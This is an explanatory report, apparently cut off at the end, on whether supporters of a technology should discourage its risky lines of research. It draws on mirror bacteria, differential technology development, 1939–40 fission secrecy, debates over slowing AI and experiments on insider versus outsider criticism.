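# Whether a technology's supporters should discourage its risky lines of research

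## The question and the terms it needs

In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) asked fellow biologists not to create mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes made from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Some of these 38 scientists had hoped to build such organisms themselves.

People who want a technology to succeed sometimes try to turn their own field away from research they think is dangerous, though two of the mirror-life scientists, writing for Think Global Health, called their own warning rare. In this report, a supporter, or insider, is someone who wants a technology developed and works on it, funds it or argues for it. An outside critic opposes or doubts the technology and has no stake in its success. A line of research is an approach that researchers can drop while the rest of the field continues. Steering means changing which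 lines receive money, people and prestige.

Whether supporters can steer a field at all, whether they do it better than outside critics, and whether they should try are separate questions, and an answer to one settles little about the others. Supporters might get a better hearing than critics and still change almost nothing because funders had already decided. They might change a great deal but be wrong about the danger, so that the field loses a good approach for no benefit. Or the danger might be real, but critics might be better at stopping it through legislation.

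### Inside and outside

Most people's involvement in a technology is a matter of degree. The person building it is the most involved and would lose the most by stopping, including years of work, grants and perhaps a company. Her funders also want it to succeed, though they can usually move their money to another project. Scientists in adjacent fields know the methods and may sit on the same committees as the builders, but their careers don't depend on whether the technology works. Campaigners and legislators are less involved still, and they often need scientists to tell them what to worry about. *Do not only apply precaution afterwards*, from the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute that studies technology and society, describes one example, in which three neonicotinoid insecticides were banned only after scientists and civil society organisations had together shown flaws in the earlier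 risk assessments.

A person's knowledge of a technology and her stake in it both vary along this scale, but not always together. An investor may have a large stake in a technology and only a vague idea of how it works. Other people have a stake in a technology's failure. Anders Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development*, a survey of attempts to control technologies, finds that established industries often try to block newcomers while citing the public interest. It attributes Canada's long prohibition of margarine largely to the dairy lobby. So a listener has some reason to ask what an outside critic stands to gain, and to ask the same about an insider who warns against one line of research while seeking money for a rival line.

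Whether someone counts as an insider also depends on the group. An immunologist who warns about mirror bacteria is an insider to biology but an outsider to the much smaller community that builds synthetic cells. A laboratory experiment can give each participant one group label, but real scientists belong to several groups, and their listeners choose which one to notice.

### Persuasion, money and rules

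A field changes direction through persuasion, money or binding rules, and different people hold each.

Researchers who want to discourage a line of work must rely mostly on persuasion. They can publish a warning, decline to supervise a project, or make it known that they think less of people who work on it. This has some effect because scientists choose problems partly for their reputation. *Innovation in Technology Instead of Thinking?*, an article on how evaluation shapes academic research, describes researchers as needing problems that are safe enough to produce publications yet daring enough to look cutting-edge. If respected colleagues stop regarding a line as cutting-edge, researchers have one less reason to choose it. Persuasion doesn't work on someone who doesn't care what those colleagues think. A researcher, company or state that continues when the others stop is a holdout.

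Government agencies, philanthropies and companies fund research. Sandberg remarks that academic research follows funding readily, "perhaps too readily". Funders can refuse to support a line of research, pay for a safer one, or pay for criticism. The Rathenau Instituut points out that they can require a research programme to organise counter-research, as happened in NanoNext, a Dutch nanotechnology programme. Consumers also have some indirect influence over what companies develop. *The worsening divergence of biotechnology* (2023) describes how sceptical buyers can put investors off a technology.

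Withholding funding works less well when others can pay for the research. In 1996 the US Congress passed the Dickey-Wicker amendment, which barred federal funding for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos. Private funders kept embryonic stem cell research going, and according to Sandberg, several US states also funded it to stop it from moving abroad.

Legislatures, regulators and the parties to treaties make binding rules. Sandberg looks at historical examples, some of them centuries old, and concludes that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single body decides and enforces. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives are strong, and when many parties have a say. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict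 the export of strong encryption and largely failed, because code is easy to copy. A 1995 international protocol against blinding laser weapons was more successful. States agreed to it before anyone had used such weapons in battle, and most have kept to it, although some have developed lasers that dazzle people or blind sensors instead.

Persuasion and rules overlap in the moratorium, a halt to a kind of research for a set time or until certain conditions are met. Researchers can agree to one among themselves, or a government can order it. Supporters who are working scientists can seldom do more than persuade, so to get money withheld or a law passed, they have to persuade funders or legislators. The mirror-life scientists asked funders to refuse the work and governments to consider laws against it. When a legislature bans something after scientists have pleaded for the ban, credit is hard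 to assign, because insiders made the argument but an outsider imposed the ban.

### Differential technology development

Holding back some technologies and advancing others for the sake of safety is usually called differential technological development, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002), on threats to humanity's survival or future potential, observes that bans are imperfect. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single breach could end humanity if the banned technology is a self-replicating machine that can live in the natural environment. Bostrom also doubted that anyone could stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, though critics dispute this. He suggested the more modest aim of controlling how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order.

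He called the resulting policy differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He added that how much control we have over this "depends on how we define 'we'". He did not pursue the point, but it matters because a government, a funding agency and a dozen worried biologists have very different amounts of control.

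Other writers broadened the idea. A post for the research group Convergence Analysis classifies differential technological development as a special case of two broader concepts. These are differential intellectual progress, which also covers work in philosophy or the social sciences, and differential progress, which covers any lasting change that affects risk, including political change.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned Bostrom's suggestion into a principle for research policy, which is to use the risk-reducing interactions between technologies "by affecting their relative timing". This shifts the emphasis from whether a technology is good or bad in itself to how it affects other technologies. A technology can reduce another's risk in several ways. Safety technologies modify the risky technology, as carbon capture does when it makes a power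 station emit less. Defensive technologies leave it as it was and protect people from harm, as seat belts do in a car. Substitutes provide the same benefit another way, as solar panels do by supplying electricity without coal.

Sandberg and his co-authors use low-emission energy as their main example of the principle, and Sandberg explains in his own survey why timing matters there. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 per cent with every doubling of total shipments. At that rate, ten doublings reduce the price to about 11 per cent of its starting level. Buying early modules, before they are competitive, therefore brings forward the date when solar power can compete with fossil fuels.

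The example is a weaker precedent for discouraging research than it seems, though, because it shows people speeding up a substitute. Nobody had to persuade petroleum engineers to abandon petroleum. Most writing on differential development also tends to focus on acceleration, which is understandable because Convergence Analysis and Sandberg both observe that cutting a field's funding provokes far more resistance than offering new funding. The accelerating half of the idea has its own name, def/acc (for defensive acceleration), which *Beyond Defensive Technology* traces to Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

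Acceleration may not be enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on it against the misuse of advanced AI, because the defences would have to work in every domain where an attacker might strike. If they can't, someone must also do the less popular work of discouraging risky research. The peer-reviewed version of Sandbrink and colleagues' paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), gave the principle that new name. Its summary describes a choice to "delay or halt" risky technologies, whereas the earlier version's summary mentioned only delaying them.

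All of this assumes that people can tell risky technologies from protective ones in advance. Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that they can do this reliably. A seemingly defensive technology, such as a shield against nuclear missiles, might make a country feel freer to strike first. Bostrom himself, in 2002, listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, since it might help to control nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now think work on superintelligence reduces risk, and he wonders whether such judgements mainly follow what people are worried about at the time.

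Sandberg agrees that foresight often fails. Soviet censors in the 1960s saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar and let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in designing a stealth bomber. But he thinks some dangers can be foreseen, especially when they follow from a technology's defining feature. Before anyone built a nuclear weapon, people could see that nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones. If he is right, supporters have better grounds for warning against research with a hazardous purpose than against a general method whose distant uses they have to guess.

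### One line or the whole technology

Discouraging one line of research is different from opposing a technology. People who discourage a line of research usually want the technology and would like the money to go to another way of developing it. Adamala and colleagues, for example, wanted no new restrictions on making mirror-image proteins for medicine.

Discouraging a risky line of research also differs from slowing the technology as a whole. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical economics paper, gives two reasons for slowing down. Society can learn whether a technology is harmful before everyone is using it, and it gains time for remedies such as new laws or vaccines. Both reasons apply even if no one knows which part of the technology is dangerous. That is an advantage over discouraging a single line, which works only if people pick the right one. However, a general slowdown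 also delays the technology's benefits.

A general slowdown may even make matters worse. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) contains a simple model of how. Suppose large organisations are at the scientific frontier, which advances at a rate g per year, while small organisations lag T years behind. A share s of what the large ones can do serves for defence, and a share o of what the small ones can do serves for attack. The ratio of defensive to offensive capability is then

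(s / o) × (1 + g)^T

which rises with g. Take a lag of twenty years. If progress slows from 2 per cent a year to 1 per cent, the second factor falls from about 1.49 to about 1.22, and the defenders have lost some of their lead. Discouraging a dangerous line, in these terms, means lowering o and leaving g alone. Halve o and the ratio doubles.

The result depends heavily on who poses the threat. The model assumes the threat comes from small groups that trail behind the frontier. If it comes from the leading laboratories instead, through an accident for instance, then T is zero, the second factor is always 1, and slower progress does not hurt the defenders. There is a case for lowering o in both situations, provided that this can be done without slowing everything else. That may be difficult in a field where the dangerous line of research and the useful ones share most of their methods.

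### The missing comparison

To say that steering worked, one has to know what people would have built without it, and usually nobody does. After the birth of Dolly the sheep, most countries banned or condemned human reproductive cloning, and the restriction has held. Sandberg thinks this is because hardly anyone wanted the technology. A 1977 treaty prohibits the hostile use of weather modification, and no militarily useful form of it exists yet, but the methods available at the time were weak and might have stayed weak without the treaty.

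Nuclear power raises the same difficulty in reverse. Nielsen thinks it plausible that public opposition stopped or long delayed some kinds of reactor by making them too expensive to develop, so engineers never explored many possible designs. Because opposition affects commercial potential, as he points out, it can't be ruled out as a cause even if those designs had little commercial potential. There are also no cost figures for reactors that no one designed.

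Abandoned work also leaves few traces. A student who hears a warning and picks another topic doesn't publish a paper about it, and grant committees have no record of proposals that were never written. This loss of evidence is probably greatest when steering is most effective. According to the Collingridge dilemma, named after the writer David Collingridge, people have most influence over a technology early on, when they know least about it. Successful discouragement at that stage might consist of a few conversations. Public fights over margarine or encryption, by contrast, leave laws, lawsuits and newspaper stories, so a historian who collects cases will find too many late and bitter ones to estimate a success rate from them.

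Comparing places helps a little. *The worsening divergence of biotechnology* describes how European buyers and regulators have remained reluctant about genetically modified crops through decades of research and sales, so one can look at what plant breeders achieved in countries where people had fewer doubts. But Europe differs from those countries in other ways, and a company that can't sell a crop in one market may do the same research for another. Displacement is the share of abandoned work that others take up. After the Dickey-Wicker amendment, a count of federal grants alone would have suggested that Congress had nearly shut down research on embryonic stem cells, because that count would have left out the private and state money that replaced some of those grants.

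## Arguments for and against restraint led by supporters

Supporters often see a hazard early because they think hardest about how to make the technology work. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began looking in 1933 for a way to release the energy in atomic nuclei. By 1935 he was telling colleagues in Britain that his ideas could cause an industrial revolution but might cause a disaster first. Nobody discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus, until the end of 1938. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes Szilard as the only person who concentrated on the problem in those years. No outside critic could have given the warning, because almost nobody else knew of the hazard.

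Supporters are also hard to dismiss as people who dislike the field. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who expects that pushing to slow AI research through regulation would make AI researchers see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". People would find it harder to say this about a colleague who had spent ten years building the technology.

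A supporter may also know what her colleagues could work on instead. People who give up a line of research still have skills, equipment and half-trained students. Grace, for example, suggests moving investment from AI projects that produce large but poorly understood capabilities to projects that try to understand those capabilities. Few critics know a field well enough to propose a substitute like this and judge whether it would work.

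Finally, established supporters edit journals, sit on grant panels and write references, which gives them a reach that outsiders could hardly get without a law. In 1939 nearly every important American physics paper passed through the office of John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*. When Szilard and his friends wanted to keep certain results secret, they recruited Tate, who could put them in touch with anyone else working on the subject.

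These arguments assume that supporters want to use their advantages, but they have reasons not to. Many of them profit from the field, and even those who act in good faith may appear to profit from it. Szilard patented his ideas because he saw no other way to control their use, and he persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. According to Weart, leading British physicists suspected that he was after money.

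The people who worry most may also leave. If 20 of a laboratory's 100 researchers think a project is dangerous and half of them resign, the worried share falls from 20 per cent to about 11 per cent, and the remaining 10 will find the next internal argument harder to win. Those who resign can speak more freely, but they lose insider advantages such as a vote and, gradually, up-to-date knowledge.

Supporters who stay in a field may share its goals so completely that they never ask whether it needs the dangerous line of research. An essay about AI and a reply to it examine what happens when a technology's safety advocates and builders are this close.

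### The fossil fuel comparison

In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared AI to a world in which oil companies and environmental activists belonged to one happy community. Two of the biggest AI safety teams were inside DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies making AI more capable, and people worried about AI had helped to found both. Readers kept asking him why the worried people didn't act more like environmentalists and lobby for burdensome regulation, or at least "glare a little" at friends who took jobs advancing AI.

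His main answer was that shaming works only on people who can feel shame, so a campaign against AI companies would do the most harm to those that took safety seriously, and companies that cared less would take the lead. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook to build it in 2044, or China to build it in 2048. He made up these dates and conceded that a much longer delay, say from 2030 to 2060, might change the answer.

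How long a delay must be to be worthwhile depends on how much more dangerous the second builder is. Suppose the careful company would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the careless one, building on the same day, a 30 per cent chance. Giving up the lead is then worthwhile only if the extra years of safety research cut the careless company's risk by more than a third. Four years might or might not be enough. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, so Alexander has identified a real danger but hasn't shown that it outweighs the benefit of delay.

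Alexander also thought hostility toward the AI companies would harm safety work. The companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the newest models, and they might stop. Most of the researchers the safety field hoped to recruit were students, academics and open-source programmers who liked AI research, and they might come to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Friendly companies were listening to a proposal for a shared policy on publishing dangerous results. They might also help draft regulation that allowed only three big companies to work on artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI as capable as people in every area), and only slowly. Alexander disliked the idea of companies designing rules that shut out their competitors, but said he would accept it if necessary.

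These drawbacks count against hostility from outsiders and in favour of friendly pressure from within. The worry about shame, however, applies to friendly pressure too, because even a gentle word from a respected colleague works best on careful people. Any kind of persuasion will tend to remove the most conscientious people from a dangerous line of research first, whereas a law also applies to careless companies, at least within one country.

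Jeffrey Heninger replied in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. He thought that safety researchers and company researchers mixed so easily because they agreed about nearly everything. Both groups believed that humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AGI was the most useful tool for building one. They differed mainly over how hard it would be to align AGI with human values. Heninger pointed out that outsiders can reasonably reject all of these shared beliefs. They may doubt that humanity should have long-term goals, that those goals should be utopian, that the obstacles are mostly technological, or that AGI is the best way past them. He accepted the first two claims with some caution, was undecided about the third and rejected the last.

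He divided environmentalists into three kinds. Some want less economic activity. Some want abundant energy from sources other than fossil fuels. Others accept that fossil fuels will remain important and try to make them cleaner, with smokestack scrubbers or pipelines that leak less. He thought only people in the last group could really belong to a fossil fuel community, and that AI safety researchers resembled them. He wanted more people to follow the equivalent of the second group's approach by working directly on disease, ageing or cheap energy, without assuming that someone must build AGI first.

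Heninger was relying on his impression of a community, without a survey. If he was right, though, insiders will be better at discouraging some things than others. An engineer who works on pipeline safety can talk her company out of a bad valve, but she is unlikely to ask whether the world needs the pipeline. Biologists could give up mirror bacteria and still pursue the rest of biology. But when the dangerous line of research is the field's central ambition, most people with standing in the field share that ambition. Heninger hoped for people who support technology in general but are outsiders to AGI, so the researchers they most needed to persuade might not listen to them as they would to insiders.

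### Whether caution is a betrayal

Katja Grace, who also writes for AI Impacts, answered Alexander by objecting to the idea that safety advocates who push for slower progress are "defecting" against their friends in the companies. She argued that most AI researchers don't want to destroy the world and many already take the risk seriously, so a request for caution is in their interest too. She wrote that advocates who fear retaliation from companies should say so and stop describing their own caution as a moral lapse.

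Grace argues that even if a push for slower progress would ruin relations between safety researchers and companies, that is a reason only for safety researchers to hold back. Many people outside that group have a stake in the matter and no such relationships to lose. This weakens the case for leaving restraint to supporters. She also thinks outsiders don't need much expertise to slow a broad area of activity, because ignorant regulators do so every day without meaning to. That argument doesn't apply to stopping a single line of research, which requires knowing which line to stop and which to leave alone.

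Her reply about races takes a little arithmetic. In an ordinary arms race, she supposes, each player has ten units of wealth, building weapons costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other owns. Building always pays. She then adds a 50 per cent chance that any building at all destroys everything. The first player's expected gains and losses become:

| First player | Other player builds | Other player holds back |
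|---|---|---|
| Builds | −6 | −1 |
| Holds back | −10 | 0 |

Someone who builds alone is equally likely to gain ten units or lose ten, and loses one more unit either way, for an average of −1. It is now better to hold back if the rival does too, though building is still the better choice against a rival who builds.

With Grace's payoffs, the best choice depends on p, the probability of disaster. Building alone is worth 9 − 20p, which turns negative once p is above 45 per cent. Against a rival who builds, building beats holding back until p reaches 90 per cent. Both players should therefore build when p is below 45 per cent and hold back when it is above 90 per cent. In between, each should copy the other, so a great deal depends on what each expects the other to do. Supporters might be especially useful in this range, since researchers in rival laboratories know one another and can say credibly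 what their own laboratory intends.

Grace says that her numbers are invented and her models flawed. The players may also disagree about p, the risk. Suppose one laboratory puts it at 10 per cent and another at 60 per cent. The optimistic laboratory will build regardless, and if the worried one knows this, it does better by building too. Assurances between friends won't help unless someone changes the optimistic laboratory's estimate.

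### Whether what can be built will be built

A more sweeping objection is that restraint is pointless because someone will eventually develop every feasible technology. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) states a careful version, the Technological Completion Conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The reasoning is that a neglected route gets easier as instruments and understanding improve elsewhere, until even a tiny effort is enough.

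He gave two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of work. Or people might continue research but never develop some technology that they could have. Successful permanent restraint would be an example of the second.

The conjecture also sets no deadline, so funding decisions can still bring some capabilities forward and leave others until later. Bostrom (2019), in a paper on the hypothesis that some discovery could devastate civilisation by default, argued that timing alone can justify the effort. A delay gives protective technologies time to arrive first, and governments may be better able to handle the threat when it comes. He was less hopeful about lasting dangers, because a short delay won't solve the problem if a defence is much harder to develop than the weapon.

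Researchers tend to use the inevitability argument selectively. *Differential technological development*, an introductory post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces a passage from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) in which a policymaker proposes to cut funding for a risky field. Scientists object that the cut is futile because someone elsewhere will do the work. Bostrom observes that they almost never make this argument against an increase, although by the same logic the extra money would be wasted. He suspects a self-serving bias, but also considers that the double standard may be rational. If a technology gives its inventors a small benefit and does everyone a larger harm that will come regardless, a country might as well develop it and take the benefit.

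Many technologies have been delayed in the past. Grace points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, yet nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year and nobody was trying to stop penicillin. She also lists valuable technologies slowed by concerns about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, geoengineering and human genetic modification. Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned, though he says many still need analysis. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on closer studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers.

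The cases on Grace's list weaken the crude claim that strong incentives quickly overcome any resistance, which is the claim supporters usually have to answer. No such list can refute the conjecture itself, because someone may still build each item in a hundred years. Most of the delays also involve regulators, public opinion or neglect as well as scientists, so they are weak evidence of what supporters can do by themselves.

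### Fission secrecy, 1939 and 1940

Physicists tried to restrain themselves just before the Second World War, and for a few weeks their success depended on one laboratory in Paris. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the fission may release more neutrons, and enough of them can start a chain reaction by splitting other nuclei. In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, wanted to keep experiments on this possibility secret. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and believed that publication was basic to scientific morality.

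On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on fission. Their letters and cables show that this first approach was tentative. Szilard mentioned the possibility of bombs "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments", but said he was writing only to explain a cable he might send later. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, and mentioned his own experiments but not secrecy. No cable came, and in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

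By then Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing. Fermi agreed to delay their papers because his colleagues outvoted him, and at the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals wouldn't print them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists agreed to support the plan, Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts, and a group in Washington promised to withhold its future results. In early April Joliot cabled that he had studied the question and favored publishing.

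Accounts differ on why Joliot refused to join the pact. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, attributes the refusal to a letter that American physicists had sent to the *Physical Review* before everyone had joined the agreement. In his first cable, Joliot complained instead about a press report on the Washington group's work, which Szilard considered harmless. Joliot wrote to Szilard later that April that he agreed with a pact in principle, but that it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to study the question. Weart, who also used the French team's later recollections, adds that the team disliked secrecy, feared that rivals would overtake them, and needed the credit to get money for nuclear power. They also found it hard to believe in a pact whose only visible backers were two refugees loosely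 attached to Columbia. He thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have carried more weight.

All of these explanations could be partly true, and they fit Grace's middle case, in which a player holds back only if it expects the others to. Joliot had some concern about the danger, but he had little reason to expect everyone else to hold back and a good deal to lose if he alone kept quiet.

His refusal ended the scheme. The Columbia physicists released their papers, and the French published an estimate that each fission produced between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). That paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, to alert their governments. A single group that publishes can give everyone the information. If ten laboratories each have an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all ten keep it is about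 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰).

A second attempt at secrecy went better. In 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing them down inside a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but he agreed after George Pegram, a senior colleague, eventually made the same request. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave it up, and relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley that contained an essential step towards plutonium, though its authors had missed the connection with fission. Scientists protested, and Gregory Breit, a physicist who had recently joined a division of the National Research Council, used his position to persuade journal editors to send him sensitive papers before publishing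 them. Within weeks he and his colleagues had stopped American publication of important fission research.

Unlike Szilard in 1939, Breit held an official post and was acting while France was collapsing in the war. He also had to organise physicists in only one country. However, the physicists were restraining publication, not research, and Szilard spent the same months pressing the American government to support fission work. The episode is good evidence about how insiders keep a secret, but much weaker evidence about whether they can persuade one another to abandon a line of research.

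### How much displacement takes back

Suppose a share s of the effort on a line of research stops, and others replace a share r of what stopped. Total effort then falls by

s × (1 − r)

In a hypothetical case, supporters persuade 60 per cent of the field to stop (s = 0.6) and others replace half of the lost work (r = 0.5), so effort falls by 30 per cent. A project that would have taken ten years then takes 10 ÷ 0.7, or about 14.3 years. A law that covers 40 per cent of the effort has the same effect if others replace a quarter of the work it stops, since 0.4 × 0.75 is also 0.3.

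Restraint led by supporters can reach more researchers than a law and still be only as effective, because when one researcher stops voluntarily, any colleague is free to take up the work. A legal ban leaves the work open only to people outside the law's reach. Those people can still do a good deal of it, as states and private donors did by paying for American stem-cell research.

Discouraged research is probably less likely to move elsewhere when nobody has yet made the technology work. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* says innovation is concentrated in a few countries with capital, educated people and the rule of law, and argues that places that flout international norms rarely attract it. Copying is much easier, since a finished design exists and everyone can see the benefits. This is a reason to discourage risky research early, although that is when people know least about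 the danger. Concentration also means there are fewer people to persuade. Grace guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown, though she says she has little evidence for this.

The formula treats all effort as equally productive, so losing Fermi counts for no more than losing an average physicist. It also assumes that time varies inversely with effort, which is wrong if the project is waiting for a single machine or idea. A public warning might attract people to the work. If others add more effort than the supporters withdrew, r is above 1 and the project speeds up. With s at 0.6 and r at 1.2, effort rises by 12 per cent.

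The model also leaves out differences between the people who stop and those who continue. The people behind the remaining 70 per cent of effort may be less careful than those who stopped, as Alexander worried. But those who stop may go into protective research, which the formula doesn't count, and nobody has measured r for most fields. Grace thinks even a year or two of delay could be valuable, because safety research continues, politics changes, and public opinion can shift quickly. She suspects that people who discuss AI tend to treat any imperfect restraint as worthless, when it has some finite effect that they could try to estimate.

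### Whether supporters ought to do it

People who understand a hazard that others can't see have a reason to speak up that others lack. In 1935, for example, Szilard could warn people about chain reactions when the public could not. Bostrom thinks that anyone who cares about the long term and is involved in invention, whether as a researcher, funder or entrepreneur, should at least try to favour safer technologies over dangerous ones. He considers it fairly obvious, for example, that people shouldn't work on biological weapons or on using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make nuclear power slightly cheaper but bomb material easier to produce.

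Scientists' knowledge gives less support to a duty to persuade others to give up research than to a duty to give it up themselves. A scientist who gives up her own project bears the loss herself, but when she persuades a field to give it up, the loss falls on other people, often those with the least. Szilard came to see this in his dealings with younger physicists at Columbia. He proposed extra salary for physicists who held back a paper before they had made a name, since it would be wrong to ask this of them without compensation. Breit planned to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. A senior researcher asks more of her students than of herself if she discourages a topic after making her reputation on it and offers them nothing in return.

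Supporters are also poor judges of how certain they should be. In 1939 Fermi, Bohr and Joliot all understood fission very well, yet thought a bomb unlikely or distant. They were right about the only design anyone had then considered, which would have needed tons of natural uranium, but Szilard was right about the danger. A student listening to both sides could not easily have told whose caution to follow.

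If others will do the work anyway, a researcher may feel that her own refusal is pointless. *‘But it will happen anyway’*, a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, criticizes this reasoning. Predicting that people will adopt a practice doesn't make it right, since they may be wrong to accept it. The prediction can still matter for two reasons. If a practice is only moderately wrong, it may be better to work on limiting the damage than to campaign hopelessly against it. And because people have often condemned innovations that later generations found harmless, a critic should be a little less sure that she is right. In the displacement formula, when r is 1 a refusal changes no outcome, so only someone who thinks it wrong to take part regardless of the outcome still has a reason to refuse.

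The oldest objection to restraint is that it limits freedom of inquiry. British scientists in the 1930s, including those who felt most responsible for the uses of their work, held that secrecy would corrupt science as well as slow it, because it interferes with open criticism. The carbon episode gives their view some support. German physicists kept believing a false measurement partly because nobody published the correct one. That was a benefit in 1940, but in peacetime the same silence would leave everybody's mistakes uncorrected. The Berkeley researchers could not have learned from a Princeton physicist's article why their own paper was dangerous, because Szilard had persuaded him to hold it back.

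Discouragement is usually milder than secrecy. Nobody has a right to a colleague's admiration or to a particular grant, and a researcher who thinks the warnings are foolish can continue with other money. The objection to discouragement is stronger when the same few people control most of the grants, journals and jobs, because their advice is then hard to tell from a ban. Mistaken caution can also harm people. Grace notes that American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s until the 2000s, while the bacterium killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

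Critics can also object that self-restraint prevents public control. If scientists seem to be handling a danger, legislators may see no need to act, and the people who benefit from the technology continue to decide which of its risks matter. Alexander's imagined bargain with three AI companies shows how well this could suit the companies. Whether the objection is fair depends on what the supporters ask for. It does not fit the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria, because they asked governments to consider laws.

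In the fission case, Szilard asked the government's uranium committee for help with secrecy in April 1940, but an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they thought necessary. Their voluntary system therefore did a job that officials had chosen to leave to them. It also kept the public out of the decision. According to Smyth, Breit's subcommittee on uranium had six members, all scientists, and the arrangement was still nominally in effect in June 1945, two months before most people learned about the secret work.

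## Experiments on criticism from inside and outside a group

One argument for leaving it to supporters to discourage risky research is that their colleagues find them harder to dismiss than outside critics. Psychologists have tested a general version of this claim for more than twenty years, mostly using people's loyalty to a country, race or university.

In the standard experiment, people read a short criticism of a group they belong to. Some believe a fellow member wrote it, and others believe an outsider did. They then rate how constructive, threatening or insulting the comment is, and how intelligent, trustworthy or likeable its writer seems. The two versions are identical except that the member writes "we" and the outsider writes "they". If the average ratings differ, readers must be reacting to who they think wrote the comment.

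*It's OK if we say it, but you can't* (Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson, 2002) reported three experiments. In the first, Australians read scripts in which a speaker praised or criticised Australia. They took criticism from another Australian surprisingly well but became defensive when the speaker was foreign. University students reacted the same way to criticism of university students. In the last experiment, readers considered an insider's criticism more legitimate and constructive than an outsider's. Praise was equally welcome from either kind of speaker, so a general dislike of foreigners can't explain the results. Psychologists call this pattern the intergroup sensitivity effect.

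Researchers usually express the size of this effect as d, the difference between two average ratings divided by the spread of individual ratings. *Data from Message Source Effects on Rejection and Costly Punishment of Criticism* (Thürmer and McCrea, 2025) puts the typical effect in earlier research between 0.63 and about 1.0. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.63 means that someone who reads the insider's version will rate it more favourably than someone who reads the outsider's about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. But *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect* (Thürmer and McCrea, 2021) describes the classic studies as largely underpowered, with too few participants to detect the effect dependably. Small studies tend to overestimate the effects they find, because a small sample can establish an effect only if it looks large.

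### Experience and motive

People may have good reason to discount an outsider's criticism of a group, because she usually knows less about it than its members do. Hornsey and Imani tested this explanation in three experiments in *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside* (2004). In the first two, Australians read criticism of their country from an Australian or from a foreigner with more or less experience of it. They responded more defensively to foreigners, however much experience the foreigners had. In the University of Queensland's *It's ok if we say it, no one else can* (2004), Hornsey said that foreigners who had lived and worked in Australia for several years fared no better than those who had never been there.

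Readers thought Australians were more likely to mean their criticism constructively. This belief, unlike beliefs about experience, helped to account statistically for the difference in how they judged the speakers. The evidence on motives is weaker than the evidence on experience, since the researchers only measured readers' beliefs about motives and did not vary them. In the third experiment, experience did not help outsiders, but a lack of it could hurt insiders.

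If scientists react as these Australians did, biologists will be no more receptive to criticism from a philosopher or lawyer who has spent years learning molecular biology than from one who hasn't. Better arguments may not help either. *The intergroup sensitivity effect in mergers and acquisitions* (Liang, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which high-quality arguments did not reduce the effect. Biologists may also get a poor hearing if they have never worked on synthetic cells, because they may look like insiders without experience. If a supporter's advantage depends on her seeming to mean well, it should shrink when she stands to gain from her own advice.

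### Listeners who belong to neither group

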